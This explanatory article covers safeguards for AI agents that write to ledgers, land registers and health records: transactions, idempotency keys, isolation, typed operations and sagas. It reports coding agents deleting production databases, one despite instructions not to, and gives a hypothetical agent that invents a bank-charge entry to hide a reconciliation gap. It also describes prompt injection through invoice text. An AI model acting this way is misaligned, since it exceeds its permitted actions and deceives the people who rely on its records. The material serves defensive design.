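# Limiting the damage AI agents can do to authoritative records: transactions, separation of duties, reconciliation and immutable logs

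## Authoritative records and what changes when an AI agent can write to them

An authoritative record system is a store of records that people and other systems treat as the official statement of fact. Examples include patient charts, land registers and a company's general ledger, which holds every sale, payment and debt and is where managers, lenders and tax authorities get their figures. Organisations have begun to let AI agents change such records. An AI agent here means a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, with permission to write to the record as well as read it. Agents make mistakes, as clerks and ordinary programs do, and record-keepers have long had ways to limit the harm from a wrong entry. The four most relevant to agents are database transactions, separation of duties (dividing a task so that no person or program can complete it alone), reconciliation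 (comparing two independently kept records of the same facts) and immutable logs (histories that nobody can alter unnoticed).

A wrong answer in a chat usually reaches one person, who can doubt it, check it or ignore it, but a wrong entry in an authoritative record reaches everyone who relies on the record to avoid rechecking the facts. If a patient's chart omits a penicillin allergy, the prescribing doctor, the dispensing pharmacist and the software that should warn them both all work from the same incomplete chart.

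HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) describes the land register for England and Wales as the "definitive and guaranteed record" of property ownership. It covers more than 27 million titles and land worth nearly £9 trillion. The registry receives around 18,000 requests a day to update the register or create a title, and about 201,000, roughly eleven times as many, to view the register and related documents. Under the Land Registration Act 2002, a person registered as owner is the legal owner until the register is corrected, even if someone forged the transfer behind the entry. The state compensates victims of fraud or error. It paid £1.6 million against 948 claims in 2025-26 and £6.0 million against about 750 claims the year before. These sums are small compared with £9 trillion, but they cover only the errors that somebody found and claimed for.

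### Transactions and double entry

Suppose Anna sends Ben £200. The bank's database has to subtract £200 from her balance and add £200 to his. If the computer fails between the two changes, Anna has lost £200 and Ben hasn't received it. To prevent this, the bank's program puts both changes in a transaction, a group of changes that the database treats as one unit. The program opens the transaction, makes both changes, and then commits, which makes them lasting and visible to everyone else. If anything goes wrong before the commit, the database rolls back the transaction by discarding the changes made so far, leaving both balances as they were. This all-or-nothing treatment is one of the four guarantees that database engineers abbreviate as ACID.

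A transaction can't be rolled back once it commits. If Anna typed the wrong account number, and the number belongs to a real account, the mistake won't cause the database to reject the transfer. After the transfer commits, the bank can correct it only with a second transfer in the other direction. This is called a compensating entry, which offsets an earlier entry but leaves it in the record.

Bookkeepers had a rule like this centuries before databases existed. Under double entry, they record every event in at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits. When a firm pays £900 for a van repair, it debits its repairs account and credits its cash account by that amount. Total debits across the ledger must therefore equal total credits. If the bookkeeper typed £90 on one side, the totals would differ by £810 and someone would look for the reason.

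The check takes little effort and catches many slips, but it misses errors that leave debits and credits equal. If the bookkeeper debits equipment instead of repairs, the totals still match, but the accounts show a £900 asset that the firm does not have, and this year's profit is too high by most of that amount. Such an entry is valid but wrong, meaning that it satisfies every rule of the system but misstates the facts.

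### Agents that already write to records

Banks have gone furthest in treating agents as members of staff. In October 2025, Axios's *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* reported that BNY had given more than 100 agents logins, email addresses and human managers, for work ranging from payment remediation (fixing payments that went wrong) to code repair. By February 2026, BNY had 134 agents alongside roughly 48,100 people, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm* puts the number of agents at nearly 140. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes a typical job, in which a fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that has not settled, and an agent can read the message and pull the records. Both BNY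 and DBS, a Singapore bank that also uses agents for back-office work, limit what their agents can do.

Software companies sell narrower versions to ordinary businesses. Microsoft's Payables Agent takes invoices from a mailbox, identifies the vendor, suggests an accounting treatment for each line and prepares a draft purchase invoice. Microsoft says the agent never posts an invoice without explicit human approval.

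In health care, *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an agent that does "discrete" bedside charting, which means it fills in separate data fields that other software can read, rather than just writing a block of notes. Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records, launched Connectors in October 2026. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that Epic's agents, and those its customers build, can now get information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. One agent run may therefore write to several record systems, and no single database can roll back all the changes.

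Government use looks more cautious, at least at the land registry. Its data scientists built an AI tool that extracts local land charges, such as tree preservation orders and planning conditions, for a new national register. The tool is closer to data-extraction software than to an agent, and its output had to pass quality checks. The registry's AI models for this work have processed more than 10 million images. Four people completed the London borough of Newham's records in four weeks, which the registry estimated would have taken 20 people three months without AI.

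In several of these cases, the model's output still goes through a person or a check before it reaches the record. It is unclear how long this will last, since much of the saving comes from skipping that review.

### How an agent differs from a clerk or a fixed program

Record-keepers are used to entries made by clerks and by fixed programs. A clerk is slow, but understands roughly what an entry is for and can answer for it afterwards. A fixed program is fast, but does only what somebody specified and tested. HM Land Registry uses such automation for its simpler cases, and its *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025) gives the example of removing a deceased owner's name. When a fixed program is wrong, it tends to be wrong in the same way every time, so one complaint can lead to the bug and every entry it affected. An AI agent writes as fast as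 a program but decides case by case like a clerk, so its errors can be both numerous and irregular.

Columbia University's Data, Agents, and Processes Lab (DAPLab) distinguishes agents that read records from agents that write to them. When an agent that only reports on a company's taxes makes a mistake, it gives a wrong answer, but an agent that files the taxes overwrites earlier filings and submits legally binding documents. The lab argues that databases, file systems and other infrastructure were designed for people who act slowly and deliberately, whereas agents act at machine speed across several systems, and the effects can spread before anyone detects them.

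If a firm's AI agent posts 2,000 entries a day, spending one minute reviewing each would take more than 33 hours, so the firm would need at least four people to review them all every day. If half a percent of the entries were wrong, there would be ten new errors a day.

Agents also treat text differently. A clerk who opens an invoice containing the words "skip the usual checks and pay today" would find the words strange and not take them as an order. A fixed program reads the amount and the supplier from set fields and ignores the rest. A language model receives its instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions it should follow. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Payables Agent does not process the body of an email, only PDF attachments of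 limited size. This reduces the exposure but does not remove it, because outsiders also write the PDFs.

When an agent can write to a record, it may also be unclear whether a person decided what to enter. An entry under a clerk's login used to be fair evidence that a person had considered the case, and a fixed program's entry at least followed a rule that a person had considered. An agent may make an entry when nobody has considered either the case or a rule for deciding it. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026) gives the example of prior authorization, the approval that a US health insurer requires before it will pay for some treatments. An agent could gather the documents and submit the request with nobody reviewing it, because it was built to avoid that review. If a denial arrives a week later, it may not be clear who is responsible for handling it or whether the care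 team will hear in time. The paper also cites an evaluation of such workflows in which agents finished the whole task only a fraction of the time, and did worse when they had to repeat it.

An agent is most useful when it can see the email, the purchase order, the ledger and the payment system together. But PYMNTS warns in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) that a company that grants all this access can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity.

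Better models will make fewer errors, and may well eventually make fewer than people do on routine work. DAPLab counters that the benefits of automation build up gradually, while the harm from a bad failure is sudden and has no limit. Its examples include a Cursor coding agent that deleted the production database of the firm PocketOS, and a Replit agent that did much the same in July 2025 despite instructions not to. This argument applies better to a deleted database or an illegal filing than to a misposted repair bill, and a missing database is also hard to overlook. The case for safeguards against less noticeable errors is simpler, because a firm can know its agent's error rate without knowing which entries are wrong.

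### The Clark-Wilson model

All four safeguards are old working practices. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, combined them into one set of rules for computers in a paper presented in April 1987. A workshop met that October to discuss the paper. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their argument that security research had followed the defence establishment's concern with secrecy and neglected integrity, which commerce needs more than secrecy. *Commercial Security*, an explanation of their model, points out that a business's records stand for real things, so somebody can count the stock and check the money to see whether the computer's records match.

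The Clark-Wilson model divides data into items whose integrity the system must protect and everything else, including input from outside. Only approved procedures may change a protected item, so nobody edits a balance directly, and someone must first certify that each procedure leaves valid data valid. Clark and Wilson called a change made this way a well-formed transaction.

The next element is a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Someone must check the list for separation of duty, so that no one on it can commit fraud alone. *Commercial Security* gives an example in which the person who enters new stock must not also check stock out, since that person could take goods and adjust both entries to match. The person who certifies a procedure also may not run it.

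Verification procedures then test whether the protected data are valid. In accounting, auditors do this by confirming that the books balance and match the outside world. Finally, every procedure must write to an append-only log in enough detail for someone to reconstruct what happened.

Database transactions, separation of duties, reconciliation and immutable logs are the present-day forms of these four parts. Well-formed transactions keep the data internally consistent. Only separation of duties and reconciliation connect the data to the facts, and the log helps people work out afterwards where the data stopped matching them. Working systems do not always obey every rule of the model. Its critics pointed to a security product that the financial world trusted although it broke some of the rules.

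An AI agent has no obvious place in this scheme. If it counts as a procedure, somebody has to certify it. A procedure that takes in outside data must either turn every possible input into valid data or reject it, and nobody can certify that of a language model reading a supplier's email. It seems safer to count the agent as a user, with its own login and a short list of certified procedures that it may call. However, Clark and Wilson's users were people, and it is far from clear that two copies of the same model count as two users for separation of duty.

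### An invented accounts-payable agent and six errors

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent for accounts payable. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders, chooses the accounts, schedules the payments and maintains the file of supplier details. It posts 2,000 entries a day and, unlike Microsoft's product, does not wait for approval. In this example, six things go wrong.

1. A crash leaves an invoice half posted. The agent debits office supplies by £1,200, the server fails, and the matching credit to the supplier's account never follows.
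2. A retry pays a bill twice. The agent sends £3,000, the bank's confirmation gets lost on the way back, and the agent sends the payment again.
3. A stale read overwrites a colleague's correction. The agent reads a supplier's record at 9:00. At 9:01 a colleague corrects the payment terms from 60 days to 30. At 9:02 the agent saves its own copy of the record, and the terms are 60 days again.
4. The agent books a repair as equipment. This is the £900 van repair, and the books still balance.
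5. The agent changes a supplier's bank details on the strength of an unverified email. The supplier did not write the email. The next invoice is genuine, the amount is right, and the money goes to a thief.
6. The agent covers an unexplained difference with an invented entry. The ledger shows £410 more cash than the bank statement does. The agent posts £410 of bank charges that the bank never made, and the difference disappears.

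The cost of each error depends largely on the detection delay, the time between the error's commit and its discovery. The supplier in error 5 will probably complain about the missing money within weeks, but nobody outside the company has a reason to complain about the van. If the first real check comes after 20 working days, some 40,000 entries will have been added since the mistake, and one of them may be a month's depreciation on a piece of equipment that does not exist. By then the mistake is a persistent error, with other entries based on it. Error 6 is a hidden error, because the agent aimed the false entry at the comparison that would have revealed the problem.

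## What the four database guarantees stop and what they let through

ACID stands for atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) described a transaction as all or nothing (atomicity), as having effects that survive failures (durability), and as "a correct transformation" of the data (consistency). *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (Haerder and Reuter, 1983) coined the acronym. The fourth property, isolation, means that transactions running at the same time do not interfere with one another.

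Atomicity, isolation and durability deal with crashes and collisions between transactions, and modern databases handle both well. Consistency covers only the rules that somebody has given the database, so a van repair entered in the wrong account gets through unless it breaks one of them.

### Atomicity and the half-posted invoice

A database keeps a write-ahead log so that it can undo a half-finished transaction. The log is a file on disk where the database records the old and new values of every change before making it. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, by Gray, McJones and colleagues, describes an early recovery system for an experimental IBM database. Each operation in that system came with a way to undo it and a way to redo it.

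In the invented company, the server fails while the agent is posting a £1,200 invoice for office supplies (error 1). If nothing had gone wrong, the log would have received four lines:

1. Transaction 501 begins.
2. Transaction 501 changes office supplies from £8,000 to £9,200.
3. Transaction 501 changes the debt to the supplier from £3,000 to £4,200.
4. Transaction 501 commits.

The server fails after line 2. When it restarts, the database reads the log, finds that transaction 501 began but never committed, and puts office supplies back to £8,000. If the server had failed after line 4, the database would have used the new values in the log to finish any changes that had not yet reached the main data files. The transaction therefore commits once line 4 is on disk, even if the main data files are out of date.

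This helps only if both changes belong to the same transaction. Suppose the company gives its agent one tool that debits an account and another that credits one, and each tool commits its own change. If the server fails between the two calls, the log contains one complete transaction, and recovery will preserve the half-posted invoice. The company can avoid this by giving the agent a single tool that posts the whole invoice in one transaction, so the agent can't post only half.

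### Retries and idempotency keys

Atomicity doesn't stop the agent from paying the £3,000 bill twice (error 2), because each payment is a complete transaction. The agent sends the payment and gets no reply. Either the request never reached the bank, or the bank paid and its confirmation was lost, and the agent can't tell which. If it gives up, the supplier may go unpaid, but if it tries again, the supplier may receive £6,000.

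Some writes are safe to repeat, and engineers call them idempotent. For example, setting a supplier's payment terms to 30 days twice still leaves them at 30 days. Creating an entry is not idempotent, because two requests to create an entry create two entries (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, *CoAgent*, 2026).

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across every attempt at one payment. It works like this:

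1. Before the first attempt, the payment tool makes a key, such as "supplier 88, invoice 4471".
2. The tool sends the key along with the payment request.
3. The bank makes the payment and stores the key in one transaction, under a rule that no two payments may have the same key.
4. If the request arrives again, the bank finds the key, pays nothing, and returns the result of the first attempt.

Gray proposed much the same for physical actions, where the device should record that it has acted and ignore any command to act again.

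With an AI agent, it is safer for the tool to build the key from the supplier and invoice numbers than to rely on what the model writes. If the model makes up a new key for each attempt, the bank will treat the second attempt as a new payment. A key computed from the text of the request is also risky, because an agent that crashes and restarts the task may not write the same request twice. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models five times on each of 50 clinical tasks, with identical inputs. With some randomness allowed, Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 43 of the 50 tasks, and in all 43 its orders differed between runs. In 26 of them it placed an order on some runs and none on others. These models are far weaker than the best ones, and the paper does not claim that its rates apply elsewhere, but any model that samples its output may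 word a request differently the second time.

The agent also needs accurate replies. Bellibatlu and colleagues took their tasks from *MedAgentBench* (2025), a set of 300 clinical tasks such as ordering a blood test or a referral. When an agent submits a write, the benchmark checks that the request is readable and reports success without carrying it out. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to two addresses on the benchmark's record server, which created the order at one and rejected it at the other. An agent in the benchmark would have received a success message both times, so it would have had no reason to retry the rejected order.

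### Isolation and the shared budget

Isolation comes in several levels. The strictest, serializable isolation, guarantees the same outcome as running the transactions one at a time in some order. It can slow a busy database, so many databases use a weaker level by default.

The simplest failure at the weaker levels is a lost update, in which two users read a record, both change it, and the second save overwrites the first. Error 3, in which the agent puts a supplier's payment terms back to 60 days, is a lost update.

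Snapshot isolation is a popular middle level of isolation. Each transaction sees the data as they were when it began, and if two concurrent transactions change the same row, only the first to commit succeeds. This prevents lost updates between transactions, but it allows write skew, in which two transactions read the same data and then change different rows.

Suppose a department has a budget of £1,000 and has already committed £900 of it, with one row in the database for each commitment. Two purchasing agents go to work at the same moment:

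1. Agent A's transaction adds up the commitments and finds £100 left.
2. Agent B's transaction does the same and also finds £100 left.
3. Agent A adds a row that commits £80, and its transaction commits.
4. Agent B adds another row that commits £80, and its transaction commits.

The department has now committed £1,060. Snapshot isolation allows this because the agents added different rows, and no single row has two competing changes.

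Under serializable isolation, the database also tracks what each transaction read. Agent A's and agent B's totals each left out the other's £80, so each transaction must have come before the other. That is impossible, so the database aborts one of them, and when that agent tries again it finds only £20 left. In the general test that Lyu and colleagues describe, an arrow runs from each transaction to every transaction that must come after it. If the arrows never form a loop, the outcome matches some serial order.

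### Agents that think for minutes

In the budget example, each agent read and wrote inside one transaction. A real agent is more likely to read the budget with one tool call, think for two minutes, and commit the money with another. If each call is a separate transaction, the database has no record that the second call depended on the first, and even serializable isolation will let both £80 commitments through.

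The company could keep a transaction open while the agent works, and use locks to stop anyone else from changing what the agent has read. Ordinary transactions hold locks for milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to notice the wait, but an agent would hold them for minutes. Agents also tend to read widely before they act, so they would lock far more than they end up changing. Slow participants were a problem for transaction systems long before language models. In 1995, Korth wrote in *The Double Life of the Transaction Abstraction* that applications with people taking part in the transaction were creating new challenges.

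A version check avoids the wait. Every record has a version number that goes up by one with each change, and a save succeeds only if the number has not changed since the agent read the record. In error 3, the agent reads version 7 of the supplier's record, and the colleague's correction then makes it version 8. When the agent tries to save its copy on the condition that the record is still at version 7, the database rejects the save, and the agent has to read the record again. The check needs no locks while the agent prepares its change, and it adds almost no work when nobody else has changed the record.

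However, a version check on the record being changed would not have kept spending within the budget, because each agent added a new row and had no old version to compare. The better fix is for the tool that commits the money to repeat the budget test at the last moment. It can open a short serializable transaction, add up the commitments again, and refuse if the new total would exceed £1,000. The agent can then take as long as it needs beforehand. This works because a program can redo a sum in milliseconds, but it cannot as easily redo a judgement that the agent reached by reading five emails and a contract, one of which has since changed.

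Lyu and colleagues recorded a case of this kind on a live group of servers. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty software version. Another had to set up a trial copy of one of those services with the same version as the original. The second agent read the version number before the repair, and the first agent listed the services before the trial copy existed. Both reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version. The agents never changed the same object, so a version check on each object they changed would not have caught the error.

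They then built ten pairs of conflicting tasks, half of them office work and half server repairs, and ran each pair ten times with the model DeepSeek v4 flash. With no coordination, only 13% of the runs ended correctly. Locks raised that share sharply, but the agents got stuck waiting for each other's locks an average of 0.81 times per run and finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents taking turns. The researchers also tried letting the agents work without locks and aborting any agent that had read data that later changed. This was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text by which model use is billed), because each abort discarded minutes of work.

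Their own system, CoAgent, notifies an agent when data it has read changes. The agent then decides whether its plan still holds and repairs the parts that don't. The agents worked 1.4 times as fast as when taking turns, with correctness within 5% of that baseline. In the failed runs, an agent received the notification but wrongly decided that it didn't matter. That failure rate may be acceptable for server maintenance, but the approach looks less attractive for a ledger because it replaces a guarantee with the judgement of the model that the guarantee was meant to contain.

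*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) found much lower overhead. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a form of serializable isolation that checks for conflicts instead of locking added about 8% to token use on one workload and had no clear effect on the others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens as no protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude. The two papers' results probably differ because Lyu and colleagues designed every pair of tasks to collide, and aborts add substantial overhead only when they happen often.

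No one knows how often agents collide in ordinary use. Khan found agents acting on outdated data in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads, but the workloads behind the 1% and 100% figures were built to give extreme results. The evidence that collisions happen at all is stronger. Khan reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, using deer-flow's own test. *S-Bus* (2026) reports that LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, three common frameworks for running several agents, cannot control which agent may write to shared data. It also cites an analysis of 200 recorded runs that attributed 23–31% of LangGraph failures to consistency errors. Khan, by contrast, thinks that existing catalogues of agent failures mostly cover other problems, such as repeated steps, because the usual benchmarks rarely make agents compete for the same data.

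### Consistency: only the rules somebody wrote

A database enforces consistency through integrity constraints, rules that every committed change must satisfy. The most common kinds are types (an amount must be a number), keys (an entry must refer to a supplier and an account that exist), balance rules (debits must equal credits) and limits. These catch many mistakes, but the van repair booked as equipment (error 4) and the thief's bank details (error 5) satisfy all of them.

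| Rule | An entry that it rejects | Van repair booked as equipment | Thief's bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | An amount of "nine hundred" | Passes: £900 is a number | Passes: the account number has the right number of digits |
| Key | A debit to an account that does not exist | Passes: the equipment account exists | Passes: the supplier exists |
| Balance rule | A £900 debit with a £90 credit | Passes: both sides are £900 | Passes: the change involves no debits or credits |
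| Limit | A payment above £10,000 | Passes: the amount is small | Passes: the next invoice is for a normal amount |

Language models seem especially prone to this kind of error because they are good at producing text that looks right. *One note in three* (2026) checked the output of three AI scribes, products already in use that draft clinical notes from consultations. One scribe replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Both are real drugs, so a rule requiring every drug to be on the hospital's list would accept either.

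The scribes also invented details about who the patient was. The reviewers found about 49 distinct errors of this kind across 34 consultations. One patient who gave his name as John Smith became a 32-year-old woman. Another, whose name was inaudible, became "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A database wouldn't reject that entry, because a name field accepts any text. These errors are easier to prevent than the wrong drug, though. None of the products had a patient record to work from, but a scribe connected to the real chart could take the name and sex from there.

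### Raw SQL and typed operations

A company can also limit what its agent can request. The broadest access is raw SQL, the language programs use to query and change most databases. An agent with raw SQL and full permissions can change any table in any way the constraints allow. If it tries to update one supplier's bank account but leaves out the clause that names the supplier, it gives every supplier the same account. The database will probably commit the change as long as the account number has the right format.

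The alternative is a small set of typed operations. Each one does a single job, such as posting an invoice or scheduling a payment, and takes a few fields of a set type. The company lets the agent's login run these operations but not write to the tables directly. This is close to Clark and Wilson's list of which user may run which procedure. The operations can also post both halves of an invoice together, attach the idempotency key and check the version number, so these protections don't depend on the model.

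Narrow operations can also stop some valid but wrong entries. If the operation for posting invoices offers only expense accounts, the agent cannot book a repair as equipment, and a person has to enter real equipment purchases. If no operation changes bank details, an email cannot lead the agent to change them. In both cases, the company takes a decision away from the agent without checking whether the agent would have made it well. Somebody else has to make that decision, which reduces the savings from using the agent.

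Some evidence suggests that typed operations also make agents more accurate. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues replaced the original benchmark's raw web requests with specific tools, such as one for creating a service request. Their agent, based on GPT-4.1, succeeded on 91% of the tasks, compared with a best score of 69.67% in the original paper. But they also rewrote the instructions, added worked examples and a calculator, and used a different model from the one that set the earlier record, so the tools account for only part of the improvement.

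Lyu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They gave the same model 71 server-repair tasks, once with an unrestricted command line and once with a library of specific tools that grew to 25. A separate agent built the tools, and each tool declared what it would read and write. The model completed 45 tasks with the command line and 63 with the tools, in less time and at lower cost. Judging from the records of the runs, the gain seems to have come mostly from guidance. For example, a tool that lists network ports prompted the model to compare ports. Restricting the agent didn't make it worse at its job, which is encouraging, but the result may not hold for accounting entries, on which nobody seems to have run the same comparison.

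Typed operations do less to keep the content of an entry correct. In the tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, some orders failed because the agent sent them to the wrong address or wrote them in a broken format, and a good tool would have prevented both errors. But in 28 of the 43 tasks in which Llama placed orders at the more random setting, it recorded a different code, value or dose on different runs. A good tool would still submit a wrong dose if the order was correctly formatted.

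### Orders for the wrong patient

Hospitals have measured one kind of valid but wrong entry in detail. A doctor who has several patients to see enters a drug order in the wrong patient's chart. The patient and the drug exist and the dose is normal, so the order satisfies every constraint.

Hospitals used to rely on staff to report these errors, but few did. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, found a way to count them automatically by searching for orders that a clinician had cancelled and then promptly placed again for a different patient. Of 223 such events, 170 were real wrong-patient orders. From this they estimated 5,246 wrong-patient orders in four hospitals in 2009. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the rate was 58 per 100,000 orders, and voluntary reports had suggested about nine errors a year in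 the average hospital.

They then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click to confirm them. Another group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the screen opened. A control group had no extra check. Clicking to confirm reduced the odds of a cancelled and re-placed order by 16%, and typing the details reduced them by 40%.

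So the better check still left more than half of the errors. The measure also counts only errors that a clinician noticed within minutes. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to build similar measures for other kinds of mistake. This kind of measure may work badly for AI agents, since an agent that never notices its error will never cancel the order.

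Typing the details probably works because it makes a busy person stop and look. But an agent that has confused two patients can supply the wrong patient's initials as easily as the wrong chart number. Comparing two sources makes more sense for an agent. The ordering tool could take the record number and date of birth from the referral letter, and the database could refuse the order unless both match the chart.

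Asking the model to notice a mismatch is much less reliable. *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, a study from October 2025, had six models copy diagnosis codes from visit records into a patient's file, ten visits at a time, with the option of entering "UNKNOWN" if they were unsure. The researchers altered one visit in each batch by giving it another patient's details, changing one digit of the record number, or shifting the patient's age. GPT-4.1 flagged another patient's details in only 17.4% of runs and never caught the smaller changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch. Newer models may be more careful, but a few lines of ordinary code comparing the two record numbers would have caught every changed digit.

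Products have started to include such checks. Just before an AI-written note goes in, Telepatia's *Patient Mismatch Guard* compares the patient's name on the open chart with the name of the patient in the consultation, and blocks the note if they differ. If either name is missing, it lets the note through. That spares clinicians false alarms, but it leaves cases like the inaudible name unprotected.

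### Agents that write to health records

An agent that has found the right patient still has to decide what to enter. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks based on real consultations between doctors. Unlike the original MedAgentBench, it gives the agent a working record server and then checks the server for the right orders. Tasks take about 27 tool calls on average. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with 32% on a single attempt. These models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones would probably do better.

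Many failures were omissions. Liu and colleagues compared the errors of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the agent took a broadly correct approach but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Constraints can help a little, because an ordering tool can refuse a prescription that has no dose.

When the agents failed to carry out an action, they had usually written the correct action in the clinical note but never created the order. The next doctor to read the chart could reasonably believe that the patient was already taking the drug. Atomicity does not prevent this, because it only makes changes in the same transaction succeed or fail together, and the agent never requested the order. The hospital could have a single tool write the order and the matching line of the note in one transaction, but it would still have to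 stop the agent from mentioning the drug elsewhere in free text.

### Durability and the missing intention

Durability preserves wrong entries as well as correct ones. Once the thief's bank details are committed, they will survive a power cut. The database also copies them to its standby servers and includes them in the next backup, so restoring from that backup brings them back.

flashdba's *Transactions Assume Intent. Agents Don’t Guarantee It*, an essay on a database blog, argues that this exposes an old assumption. A database checks that a user has permission and that the entry has the right form. It does not check whether anyone should have made the entry. For fifty years, according to the essay, it didn't have to, because a person had made a decision before the commit. With an agent there may have been no such person, yet the transaction looks the same in the log.

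The essay gives the example of an agent that handles supplier payments and blocks an invoice as a duplicate, but the supplier had resubmitted it because the first order was only partly filled. A person would probably have recognised the situation or asked about it. The agent broke no constraint and stayed within its permissions. An idempotency key built only from the invoice number could cause the same mistake if the supplier reused the number.

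This argument slightly oversimplifies the history. Payroll programs and standing orders have committed transactions for decades without anyone watching, and tired clerks have approved many things without thinking. Still, a payroll program at least follows a rule that somebody has considered.

The consistency guarantee in ACID covers only part of correctness. In an exchange with a reader, flashdba distinguished consistency, which concerns whether the data are valid, from intention, which concerns whether the decision was right. The distinction is fair, but the database can check any part of what makes a decision right once the company writes that part down.

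For example, the company could require every equipment entry to include an asset number that the warehouse has registered. The warehouse doesn't register van repairs, so the database would reject error 4. The company could require every change of bank details to refer to a call to the phone number already on file, logged by someone other than the agent. It could also stop the agent from blocking an invoice as a duplicate while part of the order is undelivered. Hospitals have tried something similar. AHRQ PSNet (2015) summarises a study by Galanter and colleagues of an ordering system that prompted for an appropriate diagnosis with certain drug orders. A diabetes drug is suspicious in the chart of a patient without diabetes, and the system caught some wrong-patient orders.

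How well these richer constraints work depends on where the evidence comes from. If the agent can fill in the diagnosis itself, it may choose one that fits the drug, and the database checks only that the two match. The asset number is a better test because the agent cannot write to the warehouse's list. Strict rules also block legitimate entries, such as an urgent repair that nobody had time to order properly. Companies therefore tend to add exceptions, which the agent may learn to use. Some relevant facts are not in any table. In error 5, the supplier did not write the email, but a database that holds only the company's own records cannot check that.

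## Holding back an agent's whole task until it has been checked

An agent's task rarely fits inside one database transaction. To pay a supplier, an agent may read the invoice, look up the order, post the entry, instruct the bank and email the supplier, which could take a dozen tool calls over several minutes. The ledger, the bank and the mail server each commit separately. If the agent goes wrong at the tenth call, the first nine have already taken effect, and a database rollback can't undo a payment or an email.

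A company can commit each step of an agent's task as it finishes and undo the earlier steps if a later one fails, or it can hold back all the changes until the whole task passes a check.

### Sagas and what compensation cannot restore

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, worked out how to undo steps that have already committed. They were concerned with transactions that last for hours or days, such as processing an insurance claim, which keep everyone else waiting for the data they have locked. They proposed splitting such a transaction into a saga, a chain of short transactions T1, T2, …, Tn that each commit at once and release their locks. Each step comes with a compensating transaction (C1 for T1, and so on) that makes a compensating entry. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

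- T1, T2, …, Tn
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1, for some j smaller than n

Either every step completes, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. If a step fails halfway, it hasn't committed, so the database first rolls it back in the ordinary way.

Suppose the invented company's van breaks down and the agent hires another. The department has £1,000 left in its budget, and the task has three steps:

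1. The agent sets aside £600 for the hire, which leaves £400.
2. The agent pays the hire firm a £200 deposit out of the £600.
3. The agent asks the insurer to cover the hired van, and the insurer refuses.

The saga now runs backwards. To compensate for step 2, the agent asks for the deposit back, but the hire firm's terms let it keep the money. To compensate for step 1, the agent returns the £600 to the budget. A colleague has spent £100 on tools in the meantime, so the budget stands at £300, and adding £600 makes £900. The company then enters the lost deposit as a cost, which leaves £700. If the agent had instead restored the original £1,000, the budget would no longer reflect the colleague's purchase. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the same warning about airline seats, where a cancellation has to subtract one from the current number of reservations because other customers may have booked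 since.

The deposit may not be the only loss. Sagas give up isolation, so other users can see and act on the results of an unfinished saga. If another agent wanted to spend £500 while the budget stood at £300, it would have abandoned the purchase, and nothing in the saga reverses that decision. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest a partial remedy for money moving between accounts. If one step withdraws the money and a later step pays it into the other account, an auditor who looks in between will find money missing. The database can avoid this by recording the sum in a table of funds in transit.

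Some actions have no inverse. A second letter can correct the first and a bank can stop a cheque, but Garcia-Molina and Salem note that it may not be possible to undo firing a missile. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), which applies sagas to AI agents, describes the same problem with a forfeited deposit. The order of the steps matters a lot in such cases. If the agent had asked the insurer before paying the hire firm, the refusal would have cost nothing.

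Compensation can also fail. If the compensating program has a bug, the system can neither finish the saga nor undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping an alternative version of the program or having a programmer repair it by hand, and point out that the saga at least holds no locks while it waits. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) adds that a compensation needs its own permissions. A company might let its agent make payments but forget to let it cancel them. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes putting the compensating action in the same digital token that authorises the original action.

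### When a language model plans the undo

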